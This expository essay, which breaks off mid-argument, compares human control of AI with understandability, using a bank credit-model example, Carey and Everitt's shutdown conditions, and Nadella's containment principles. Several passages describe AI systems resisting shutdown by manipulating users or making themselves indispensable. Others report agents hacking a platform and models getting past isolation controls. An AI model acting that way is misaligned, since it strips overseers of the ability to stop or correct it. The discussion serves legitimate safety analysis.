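# Human control and understandability as separate goals for safe AI, and what each means for user trust

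## What it means to control an AI system and to understand one

Human control and understandability are two properties that people ask of AI systems for safety. A system is under human control when someone can direct, correct or stop it. It is understandable when some group of people can work out how it operates and what it will do. One property can exist without the other, as can happen in ordinary lending, but they often occur together, so it is easy to treat them as a single demand.

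Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications. When a customer is refused a loan because of a low score and asks why, the clerk cannot tell her, because the model combines hundreds of pieces of data in a way that nobody at the branch can follow. Yet the bank could switch the model off today and go back to having loan officers read the files. The bank therefore controls the system, even though neither the clerk nor the customer understands it. Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough, or whether understanding is a separate safety goal. The answer also affects how far the clerk and the customer should trust the score.

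### Comprehension, instruction and control

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda about human extinction, provides useful terms for separating control from understanding. It describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems and names three human abilities that delegation needs. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, which debuggers and tools for visualising neural networks support. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through anything from program code to a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation involving the system, especially when people cannot comprehend or instruct it by the means its designers intended. Examples of control include shutting the system down, repairing it and dismantling it.

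This definition emphasizes cases where people have failed to understand or instruct the AI system, so control cannot be a mere by-product of comprehension or instruction. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and some way of telling him what she wants. She also needs to be able to revoke his access to the building, or fire him, if he starts to behave erratically, and she can do either without knowing what has gone wrong with him.

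Critch and Krueger argue that pulling the plug is a special case because it overrides whatever comes through the keyboard or the microphone. They hold that this is true even if pulling the plug is just another instruction, with the laws of physics as its interpreter. Their argument seems right, and it suggests a rough test for control. When two channels conflict, the means of control is the one that overrides the other.

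These abilities are still related. Critch and Krueger expect research on comprehension to help with instruction, and research on both to help with control, but not to replace research on control itself. They also name two conditions under which people can't rely on turning a system off. First, society may depend on the system too heavily to stop it. Their example is food distribution, and a bank that has dismissed all its loan officers faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Second, the system may act to prevent its own shutdown.

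People who design interfaces use "control" in a milder sense. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, divide a user's needs into settling what the AI should do, settling how it should do it, and checking the result. They mostly use "control" to mean steering the process, as when a musician adjusts a music generator. ARCHES would count much of that as instruction. But Terry and colleagues, too, list transparency as something users need in addition to control, and they separate checking an output from understanding it. A user can see at a glance whether a generated picture is suitable without knowing how the model produced it.

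### Understandable to whom

The ARCHES definitions refer to a human ability without specifying which human has it, and this matters in the bank example. The relevant groups are the developer who builds the system, the operator who deploys it (the bank), the user who works with it (the clerk) and the affected person who is subject to its decisions (the applicant). *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) describes a very similar division by Langer and colleagues and notes that it fits the roles defined in the European Union's AI Act.

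Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should specify who is to interpret it. They work through a loan application role by role, including past borrowers, whose data trained the model, and regulators, who may inspect it. (They call the clerk the "operator", which can confuse readers comparing papers.) Developers want to understand the model so that they can improve it. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, or what grounds she has for a challenge. The lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. The lender therefore has a reason to keep the model opaque to applicants while wanting to understand it itself.

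A system can also be open to inspection without being understandable to most of the people who inspect it. The expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which imitated specialists by applying symbolic rules, could produce a trace of each step they took. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and end users found them largely unintelligible, because the programs did not reason in a way that human experts recognised. Preece and colleagues see a similar danger in saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. These maps are clearly useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but they may seem so alien to a layperson that she trusts the system less.

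In practice, explanations have tended to reach engineers rather than users. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with organisations that used explanation tools, mainly to help engineers and data scientists audit models before release. That evidence predates today's chatbots, so it is a poor guide to what users now see. But different groups still need different things from explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors look for with the simplicity that end users want.

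Control, too, belongs to particular people. The bank can withdraw the model, the clerk can perhaps refer a case upstairs, and the applicant can do neither. With the groups named, the possible combinations look like this:

| | Someone can follow it | Nobody concerned can follow it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can stop or override it** | A credit model in the form of a small decision tree. The bank can withdraw it, and the clerk can trace every branch. | The credit model in the opening case. The bank can withdraw it, but neither clerk nor applicant can follow it. |
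| **Nobody can readily stop or override it** | The internet. Engineers can read its published protocols, but it has no owner who could shut it down. | The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that no single firm foresaw or commanded. |

The two examples in the lower row come from Critch and Krueger. They mention the internet as a machine that people cannot easily shut down by legitimate means, but it is not an AI system. In the crash, each firm could presumably stop its own program, so the description fits only the market as a whole, and only while prices were falling.

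The same system can also belong in different cells for different people. If the bank used the small decision tree and printed it on the refusal letter, the applicant could find the branch that led to her refusal. She would then understand the system about as well as anyone does and could dispute the reason for the decision, but she would still have no control over the system.

### Explanations, faithful and otherwise

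An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. It may come from the system itself or from a tool that examines it. Most banks that refuse a loan based on a model's output would give the applicant a short explanation in the letter, perhaps that her debts are too high for her income, rather than the model itself. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation from the understanding a person gains by reading it. A person can read an explanation and still understand little about the decision, and the explanation may also be false.

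*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A program that has learned to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible text, but that text may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend, and they suggest that this combination may be the worst of all. The loan applicant is in a similar position. If she spends a year paying down her debts because of the letter, but the model had scored her low for another reason, the bank may well refuse her again.

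An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an extreme, fictional tool that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to favor answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, though how to test this remains a hard problem.

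Legibility, a separate quality, is how easily a person can follow a piece of reasoning. It has become important because many language models now write out a chain of thought, or reasoning in text, before they answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the legibility of such text from 0 to 4. Five models averaged above 97 per cent of the maximum on hard problems that they had solved. However, a text can get full marks on this scale even if its reasoning is confused or gives no clue to the final answer, and Emmons and colleagues say that they are not measuring faithfulness. They also graded the models' internal text, but some products show users summaries instead.

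*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a model's written reasoning can reveal. While solving a geometry problem, a model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. The first remark made no difference, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the share from about 52 per cent to about 94 per cent. Someone reading only those two sentences could not have told which one mattered. The experiments used mostly small models on mathematics, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

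An explanation can be legible or faithful without being both. The bank's one-line reason is legible but may be false. A complete printout of the model's internal numbers would be faithful, but the applicant couldn't understand it.

### Reliance, trust and where trust comes from

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system or an institution while exposed to the risk that it fails. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people working with AI advice and insist on distinguishing the two, partly because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at maths but kept using it, and one explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The clerk who passes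 on a score because the bank's rules require it also relies on the system regardless of trust. The applicant does not rely on the model, though its output affects her, and whatever trust she has is probably in the bank.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes it as people's judgements and reliance tracking what the system can actually do in the conditions they meet. A loan officer who accepts every score from a very accurate model will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis would not call her reliance appropriate, because she is merely complying and could not pick out the bad scores. Researchers do not always measure what these definitions require. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance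 use much the same measures, such as how often people follow the AI's predictions, so a figure reported as trust may in fact measure reliance.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition about what causes trust. They say a person trusts a model to do some particular thing, which they call a contract, and that trust exists only when the person has something to lose. The loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate. Trust is warranted if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. If the officer trusts the model because its screens look expensive, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because she would trust it just as much if someone quietly made it worse. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or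 worse, and measuring it again.

Warranted trust can arise in two ways, and the difference between them matters throughout the dispute over understanding. The first, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, comes from following the system's reasoning. The person has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match her own idea of good reasoning on the subject. A doctor who cites respectable studies earns this kind of trust. A small decision tree can earn it from a loan officer, though perhaps not from a layperson, who may follow every branch without having a view on whether a lender should use it.

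Extrinsic trust comes from outside evidence, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the system's record in use, or its results on a set of test cases. This trust depends on the evaluation, so it is justified only to the extent that the cases examined resemble future cases. A credit model's good record during years of steady employment is weak evidence of how it would score people in a recession.

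The bank in the opening case can offer its clerk only extrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues give one reason to think this is a loss for her. A model might be right only half the time, but its explanation could reveal that it is usually right about certain groups of applicants. The model is no more accurate overall, but the clerk now knows when to rely on it. The example does not quite show that she needs to see the model's reasoning, since she could have learned the same thing from test results broken down by group.

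### What "beneficial" means

Control, understanding and trust are worth having mainly because people want AI systems to be beneficial, in the ordinary sense of leaving the people they affect better off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word more narrowly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he objects to building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Being beneficial is then a property of the design, which Russell hopes to prove mathematically. One result in this line of work is that a machine uncertain about what a person wants has no incentive to stop her from switching it off.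 Control is therefore supposed to follow from the design, but the three principles do not address whether users can understand the machine.

Critch and Krueger decline to define the word because people's preferences are ill-defined, change over time and conflict. The bank example shows this difficulty on a small scale, since the lender and the applicant want different things from the model, and a loan the applicant cannot repay would not help her.

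Neither control nor understanding guarantees that a system is beneficial. Russell's example of harm is the software that selects what people see on social media. The companies choose its objective, typically some measure of clicks, and could presumably change that objective or switch the software off. Russell argues that the software, in pursuing this objective, comes to manipulate users into clicking more predictably and, more tentatively, that this may be feeding polarisation. The harm he describes does not depend on anyone having lost control. Understanding a system does not prevent harm either. Suppose the first branch of the bank's small decision tree refused everyone from certain postcodes. The clerk and the applicant could both understand that rule, and the bank could delete it at any time, but the tree would keep refusing her until the bank did so.

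## The view that human control is enough

When an applicant complains that nobody can explain her score, the bank in the opening case can try to build a model that people can follow. Or it can reply that she does not need an explanation, because its staff can catch bad scores, correct them and withdraw the model if necessary. Several researchers and executives defend something close to the second answer. They value understanding mainly as a means of keeping control, and they would do without it where it isn't available.

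### Controllable AI

Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) defend this view most directly in *Controllable AI*. Writing while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, they object to the usual definitions of "trustworthy AI", which are lists of requirements. The list from NIST, the American standards agency, requires a system to be explainable and interpretable. Kieseberg and colleagues argue that many deep learning systems can't meet this requirement, because their outputs depend on an enormous number of internal values and some systems keep changing as they learn. They also doubt that competing companies and nations will choose a weaker system because it is easier to explain. They therefore assume that "no AI-system should be considered trustworthy" and ask how people can use such systems anyway.

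In a short article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger argue that people need only a way to detect when a system strays too far from its target or typical behaviour, and a way to recalibrate it or shut it down when that happens. Nobody has to know how the system reached a conclusion, right or wrong. They compare this to digestion. Scientists still do not understand many functions of the digestive system, and most people understand far less, but anybody can notice when it goes badly wrong.

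Kieseberg and colleagues add that people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other. A driver who overlooks a car often can't explain why, yet society still licenses people to drive. People usually want a human decision-maker to be more or less correct, and want someone to correct the bad decisions or make the person responsible face consequences. Kieseberg and colleagues also would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer-detection system to get explanations. The ten points are an illustration rather than a measurement, so this argument applies only where an explainable system would be less accurate.

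The techniques they list for detecting errors mostly compare outputs with something simpler. A sanity check sets limits that a correct answer cannot cross. If a system diagnoses testicular cancer in a woman, a nurse can reject the diagnosis without knowing anything about neural networks. A second model, trained on different or simpler data, can supply such limits where common sense does not. To correct errors, the operator can add fixed rules that overrule the system, such as one that discards any decision that would injure someone, however highly the system rates it. The operator can also train the system to avoid certain outcomes, build in fail-safes, and keep a non-AI alternative ready. Records of which decisions the AI made and what data it had learned from at the time support all of these measures.

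Kieseberg and colleagues also list explainability, but as a method rather than a requirement. They call it one of the most powerful ways to detect a loss of control. They admit that some of their methods conflict with other goals. Most security researchers, for instance, see a hidden override that lets an operator disable a system as a weakness. The paper is an editorial meant to start a discussion, and it reports no tests of whether the techniques work together in practice.

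The comparison with digestion is persuasive because failing digestion usually hurts, whereas many AI failures give the people running the system no such warning. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant who would have repaid. She never gets the loan, so the bank never learns of its mistake, whereas a bad loan eventually shows up as a default. The bank can therefore detect errors that cost it money much more easily than errors that harm applicants. A model that has always refused people from certain postcodes wouldn't even be departing from its typical behaviour. Kieseberg and colleagues suggest looking for such biases in the training data instead of examining the model's inner workings. That could work, but it is already a way of finding out why the model behaves as it does.

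In another respect, the comparison makes their case look weaker than it is. People can't switch off their stomachs and use different ones, but the bank can go back to its loan officers if it has kept some. This is presumably why they insist that designers must assume failure from the start and cannot add control to a finished product.

### Trusting the model least

In October 2026 the chief executive of Microsoft made a similar argument from the practice of corporate security. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, a post on X, observes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code. They can't trace what a current model does to particular training data or internal numbers. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. (By "Super Intelligence" he means today's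 most advanced systems. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* attributes the label to President Trump's rebranding of AI.)

Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wants companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, which is security staff's term for the danger that someone with legitimate access will do damage. The model need not be malicious, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. Companies have decades of practice managing this risk with employees. They can't read an employee's mind, but they can verify her identity, limit her access and log her actions. Critch and Krueger's Alice relied on the same kind of power when she revoked Bob's access to the building.

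Nadella concludes that the controls must sit outside the model. He cites a principle of information security from the 1970s that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be out of that program's reach. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a transaction but cannot approve or execute it. Similarly, the bank could let its model score applicants but allow only a loan officer to sign a refusal.

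Four of Nadella's seven principles concern evidence:

- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, so that a company can reconstruct how an outcome came about without taking the model's word for it.
- Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it fails and how it responds to attack.
- No single model should be the only support for an important outcome or the only check on its own work.
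- An audit should not depend on the model under audit.

The other three concern who controls the system and what happens when it fails. The organisation decides what a model can access and do. An authorised person can always pause or stop it mid-task, which he likens to an emergency brake. When something goes wrong, the company tells the people affected and shares the lessons with the industry.

He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". Two years earlier, according to Moore's *If you don't trust it, you're not going to use it*, he told a London audience that how far the technology spread would depend on whether people trusted it. The two statements are compatible if people should trust the whole system, including its locks and logs, with the model as only one part of it.

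Nadella still wants people to have some understanding of the model. He calls access to its chain of thought non-negotiable, and he rejects any excuse for a model that reasons in a form people can't read. But he adds that this access is neither sufficient nor dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs consistently faithful. He also warns against using one opaque model to watch another inside opaque software, which he calls "nested black boxes". He seems to want a system whose outer layers the operator can understand completely, built around a model that nobody understands very well. The log would show that the model opened an applicant's file, computed a score and drafted a refusal, but not why the score was low.

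Recent incidents give Nadella's argument some support but also show how hard it is to put into practice. Financial Express reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly and together hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack shows the danger of relying on agents' good behaviour alone. OpenAI also used isolation, a control outside the model, but according to Business Standard, OpenAI said its models got past isolation controls during cybersecurity tests. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. He presents containment as the place to start while "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, so he does not claim that containment will always be enough.

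Nadella's colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, backed the post. Almost a year earlier, Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Suleyman was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control. Kieseberg and colleagues refuse to give up capability for explanations. Someone could consistently hold both positions by thinking that control justifies the loss but explanation does not. But Suleyman also thinks that people must be able to control models in language they understand, and that they can't do so in the columns of numbers models use internally, so for him some understanding is part of control. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this view, since Albergotti notes its dominant position in enterprise software, which is where companies would presumably set permissions and keep logs. That interest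 is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What control guarantees

Kieseberg and Nadella both assume that someone will notice trouble in time and that the system will then stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out mathematically what has to be true for this to protect people.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a very capable future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users benefit from the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can escape control by shaping the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or by ignoring her when she does, perhaps by opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it stops when the human tells it to, leaves her able to judge when she should, and can be stopped without leaving her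 worse off overall.

The formal version needs a few symbols. H is the human's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". S is what the system does, and S = 0 means that it, and any other agents it has created, really have shut down. U is how well things turn out for the human, with zero as a neutral level. U₀ is how well things would turn out if the system shut down. I is the information the human has when she decides, and E[ ] stands for an expected value, the average over everything that might happen. There are three conditions:

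- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone makes the request, the system shuts down with certainty. The "do" means that the condition covers requests the human would never actually have made.
- **Vigilance.** Whenever E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], H = 0. If, given what she knows, she can expect to do worse by letting the system carry on, she asks it to stop. She may also ask more often than necessary. The system must behave so that this holds with probability one.
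- **Caution.** E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves her no worse off than neutral.

Unlike obedience and caution, which are properties of the system, vigilance is a property of the human that the system can protect or undermine. A system without caution could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A bank that has replaced its loan officers with an AI system is in roughly that position, because it has no one left to do their work if it shuts the system down.

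Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the system is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever the human can expect to do worse by letting the system continue, she asks it to stop because she is vigilant, it stops because it is obedient, and she gets U₀. In every other situation, her expected result is at least as good as U₀. On average, then, she does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected result of always shutting down is at least zero. Because the guarantee is about averages, individual conversations can still go badly, particularly when the user has little information.

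None of the three conditions requires the human to understand the system's reasoning. Carey and Everitt see an advantage in defining control through behaviour, because people can test behaviour without access to a system's internals. But information about the system still matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a chatbot's users gain 1 unit from further conversation and the other half lose 4. If users can tell which group they are in, those who would lose ask it to stop, and the average result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If they can't tell, each user's expected result from continuing is ½ × 1 − ½ × 4 = −1.5. A vigilant user then always switches the chatbot off, so the guarantee still holds but the average result is zero.

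Understanding a system better can make it easier to control, because the human doesn't have to stop it as often. This seems to be the best form of the claim that control is the goal and understanding only a means. But the human needs to know what the system will do, and might learn this as easily from a record of its past behaviour as from an explanation.

Now suppose that vigilance sometimes fails. Users know which group they are in, but a fraction q of those being harmed do not ask the chatbot to stop, because they are tired or because it has charmed them. The average result is then ½ − 2q. A few lapses do little damage, but if more than a quarter of the harmed users fail to ask, the chatbot does more harm than good while obeying every instruction it receives. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance with probability one is a strict requirement. They leave open whether existing methods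 can come close enough for safety in practice, and people who supervise automated systems are known to miss errors.

The definitions pose a further difficulty, because whether a human is vigilant and whether a system is cautious both depend on what is truly good for the human. A designer who could specify that completely would have much less need for her instructions, since the system could simply pursue it. Designers therefore have to approximate. Carey and Everitt suggest training systems to spell out the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. The first two give the human a better account of what the system is planning, and the third helps check whether she can believe it, so an advocate of control who follows this advice will do a good deal of research on understanding.

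Earlier proposals for building controllable systems meet the full definition only under strong assumptions. One such proposal, associated with Stuart Russell, is a machine that is unsure what people want. Carey and Everitt point out that such a machine may ignore instructions if the human is not very rational, or if the machine started with mistaken beliefs about her preferences. Their own algorithm meets the definition by requiring the system to satisfy the three conditions while pursuing any other goal, but it assumes the system can tell whether a human is vigilant.

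Carey and Everitt also give a reason to prefer a system that people control to one that merely does what is good for them. A chatbot might manipulate its user and do the opposite of what she then asks, yet harm nobody on average because it has worked out her real interests so accurately that it always stops when it should. But if she wants it to do as she says, it fails her completely. Their test is whether the human would still do at least as well as under shutdown if her wishes changed, so long as she remained vigilant. They show that, in general, only an obedient system that preserves vigilance passes. Human control in this sense protects her freedom to change her mind as well as her welfare.

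### Trusting the institution

If control is enough, users don't need to trust the model, but they do need to trust the institution that controls it and that institution's safeguards. This is what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, since it rests on outside evidence, but the evidence has to be about the bank as well as the model. The applicant would want to know whether anyone at the bank looks for bad scores, whether anyone listens to a clerk who reports one, and whether the bank would withdraw a profitable model.

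She will rarely be able to find out. Nadella tells companies that "a model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility", and he is right that a company should check for itself. But "us" here means the companies that deploy AI. Their customers usually have only assurances to rely on, which is the position Nadella tells companies not to accept. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports such a promise from Suleyman, who said Microsoft would stop developing any system with the potential to "run away from us". The public would have to trust Microsoft both to recognise such a system and to keep its word.

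The main objection is that a controllable system serves whoever controls it, so trusting the institution is a mistake if its interests conflict with the user's. Carey and Everitt's guarantee has the same limitation, because U measures how things turn out for one human, and they say that a system is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human. If that human is the bank's manager, the guarantee protects the manager, and the applicant's losses count only as far as the manager cares about them. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg and colleagues suggest that operators might deliberately bias a model, for example to favour a disadvantaged group, but an operator could use the same power against that group. The controller is also not always the company that users deal with. In June 2026 the United States forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off global access to two of its models, as The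 Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* mentions.

Carey and Everitt concede that human control is "not a panacea", because users may make harmful requests, and write that designers must therefore limit what users can make a system do. They think control through some democratic process might be better, but that it could also produce inappropriate requests.

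They reply that the easier a system is to control, the easier it is to hold its designers and users legally and morally accountable for what it does. If the bank can correct or withdraw its model at any time, it can't blame the model for a year of bad refusals, because the bank decided to leave it running. This also fixes a weak point in the comparison with human decision-makers, which is that a model can't face consequences the way a careless driver can. The people who could have stopped the model can face them instead.

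The reply is a good one where the harm is visible, but it is weaker where the harmed person has to show that something went wrong. Nadella's principle of independent audit requires independence from the model but not from the company that runs it, so the company could keep all the records itself. He does want companies to tell those affected when a system fails, but a company can only report the failures it has noticed, and it may not regard a wrongly refused loan as a failure. The applicant would know whom to hold responsible, but to make a case she would still need a regulator or a court with access to the records. If her complaint is that the model marked her down for her postcode, those records would also have to contain some information about why it scored her as it did.

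## The view that users must also be able to understand the system

Several writers think that control is not enough, and that designers should also make systems understandable from the start, as a goal in its own right. Michie and Johnston (1984) made an early and detailed case for this view in *The Creative Computer*, a book for general readers. They warned that computers were becoming too complicated for the people around them to follow, and used a chess program as their main example.

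### The chess table

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented the program at a computing conference in Toronto. It played only one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can usually force the win against any human opponent.

Thompson had used a computer to work backwards through every possible position, about four million of them, and find the best move in each. He stored these moves in a table. To play, the program looked up the position on the board and made the move listed beside it, without any strategy from Thompson. When it had the rook, that was whichever move put off defeat for longest.

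Two International Masters at the conference, Hans Berliner (a former world correspondence champion) and Lawrence Day (the Canadian champion), played the queen's side against the program. Every position they faced was winning, but neither could win, even after many attempts. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending so the king can help protect the rook. The program repeatedly separated them because its table contained a narrow line of play in which this delayed the loss. The masters wanted to know the strategy behind the moves. Thompson couldn't tell them, and the only explanation for any move was that it was in the table.

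The masters understood how the program worked, since anyone can follow the idea of looking up a move, but they didn't understand the ending. They couldn't see why separating the pieces helped or what to aim for in reply. Michie and Johnston's example of a useful answer is that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, but the table contained no explanations of that kind. Users can therefore inspect every part of a system and still be unable to say why any particular output is right.

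The episode involved only two players, and the table was never wrong, so it does not show that opacity causes harm. Michie and Johnston make the case for harm by imagining a similar table that runs a factory, a transport network or an air defence system by pairing situations with actions. Two supervisors, who can intervene by hand, watch it do something that looks as foolish as separating the king and rook. They can't tell whether it has broken down or found a path they can't see. If they query it, they get the same answer every time. Socrates makes the same complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*.

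### The human window

A table explains too little, but Michie and Johnston argue that a program that works everything out and can print its working explains too much. A program that searches through possible moves and replies can list every line it examined, but the list might have a hundred million entries, far too many for anyone to take in. They compare such a list to the flood of alarms and printouts that confused the operators during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

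Michie and Johnston place the "human window" between these extremes. It is the narrow band in which a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person has. People have little of either compared with a computer. They roughly estimate that a person can hold seven items in short-term memory and make 18 mental discriminations a second. A chess master copes by using concepts that each cover many positions, such as driving the king to the edge. A program's place on this scale is independent of how powerful it is, so a program outside the window may be strong or weak.

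*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, makes the idea more exact by comparing four ways of programming the same ending. The first is Thompson's table. The second is a full search, which contains little more than the rules of chess and follows every line of play to the end. The third groups positions that call for the same move and recognises each group by features of the board. The last divides the ending into stages, each with a goal that makes the rest of the game easier to win. It uses a few simple tests to choose the stage, then searches only as far as that stage's goal.

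They apply two tests to these programs. A program is intelligible if a person can understand why it works, and executable if a person could carry it out. Programs that pass both tests fall within the human window.

| Program | Memory | Calculation | Intelligible? | Executable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of positions and moves | Most | Least | No. An entry gives a move without a reason. | Yes. A person could look moves up as in a telephone directory. |
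| Full search | Least | Most | Yes. A player can check the short program. | No. Nobody can keep track of so many layers of moves. |
| Groups of positions paired with moves | Less than the table | More than the table | Probably, if players recognise the features that define each group. | Yes |
| Stages, with a short search in each | More than the full search | Much less than the full search | Yes | Yes |

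Dividing the game into stages saves so much calculation because the number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. Suppose each position allows b moves and the ending lasts d moves. A full search examines roughly b^d positions, while a search split into k equal stages examines roughly k × b^(d/k). If b = 10, d = 12 and k = 4, the full search examines a trillion positions and the staged search about 4,000. The goals of these stages are also what a player would want to hear in an explanation.

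Van Emden and Vellino conclude that concepts can save money as well as help people understand. They concede that for this ending the saving appears only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. The programs they compare all play the ending equally well, so their result does not cover tasks where an understandable system would make more mistakes. Some tasks may also have no human window, and Michie thought researchers had to find out, task by task, whether one exists.

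### Refutable decisions and what they cost

Michie and Johnston demand that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable". They don't define these terms, which most naturally mean that people must be able to examine the reasons for a decision and show that a reason is wrong. Their example is an officer whose warning system reports twenty incoming missiles. Before acting, he must be able to ask what the report is based on. Similarly, an applicant who is told only that her score is low has little to dispute. If the bank tells her that she has three unpaid debts, she can show receipts proving she paid them, though this helps her only if the debts were the real reason.

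Michie and Johnston expect making a system understandable to reduce its performance. They imagine an opponent who says that a machine should use whatever method suits it best, even if meteorologists can't solve the equations in their heads. They concede his point about efficiency but reply that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They think the sacrifice is acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. This argument works if the sacrifice is speed or memory, because the operator can buy more hardware. It is weaker for the ten percentage points of accuracy that Kieseberg and colleagues refused to give up in cancer detection, which cheaper hardware would not necessarily restore.

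An accurate system does little good if people won't use it. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its conclusions. It could have saved lives, but the doctors didn't trust it and kept using it only under pressure from their superiors. A slightly less accurate program that they could question might have helped more patients.

Michie and Johnston also rejected the idea of adding an explanation to a finished program. They compared putting a friendly interface on a very complex system to giving people in Dover telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower, which the curvature of the earth hides. They argued that the program itself has to represent the problem in concepts that its users share. They saw rule-based expert systems as a start, but Preece and colleagues observed that end users often could not follow those systems' traces. Michie and Johnston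 even suggested that factory robots should signal to each other in synthesised speech so that supervisors could listen in. Nadella's insistence on access to a model's chain of thought serves a similar purpose.

Proponents of this view insist on transparency only where a problem is so hard that people and machines must solve it together, or where lives or the management of the economy depend on the answer. But if a program schedules jobs better than a project director, they are happy for it to remain a black box. It isn't clear whether they would require transparency when a system refuses someone a loan.

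They also wrongly predicted that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable unless designers changed course. Designers did not make the changes they had called for, and people now depend on systems far more opaque than any they described. Opaque systems can evidently be useful, so the case for understanding has to rest on a narrower claim.

### Three arguments for a separate goal

Michie and Johnston wrote mostly about supervisors who could intervene. An advocate of users' understanding has to show that it matters even when competent people control the system. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) offers some support. It considers tasks that AI performs and checks more reliably than people could, and argues that people still have reasons to understand such work, including to decide what they want and to satisfy their curiosity. This paper and the earlier material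 suggest three arguments, about errors, aims and learning.

The argument from errors is the most familiar:

1. A controller can correct only the failures that someone notices.
2. Some failures are visible only to people who know the particular case, who are often users or affected people.
3. These people can recognise such a failure only if they can follow the reasons for the output.
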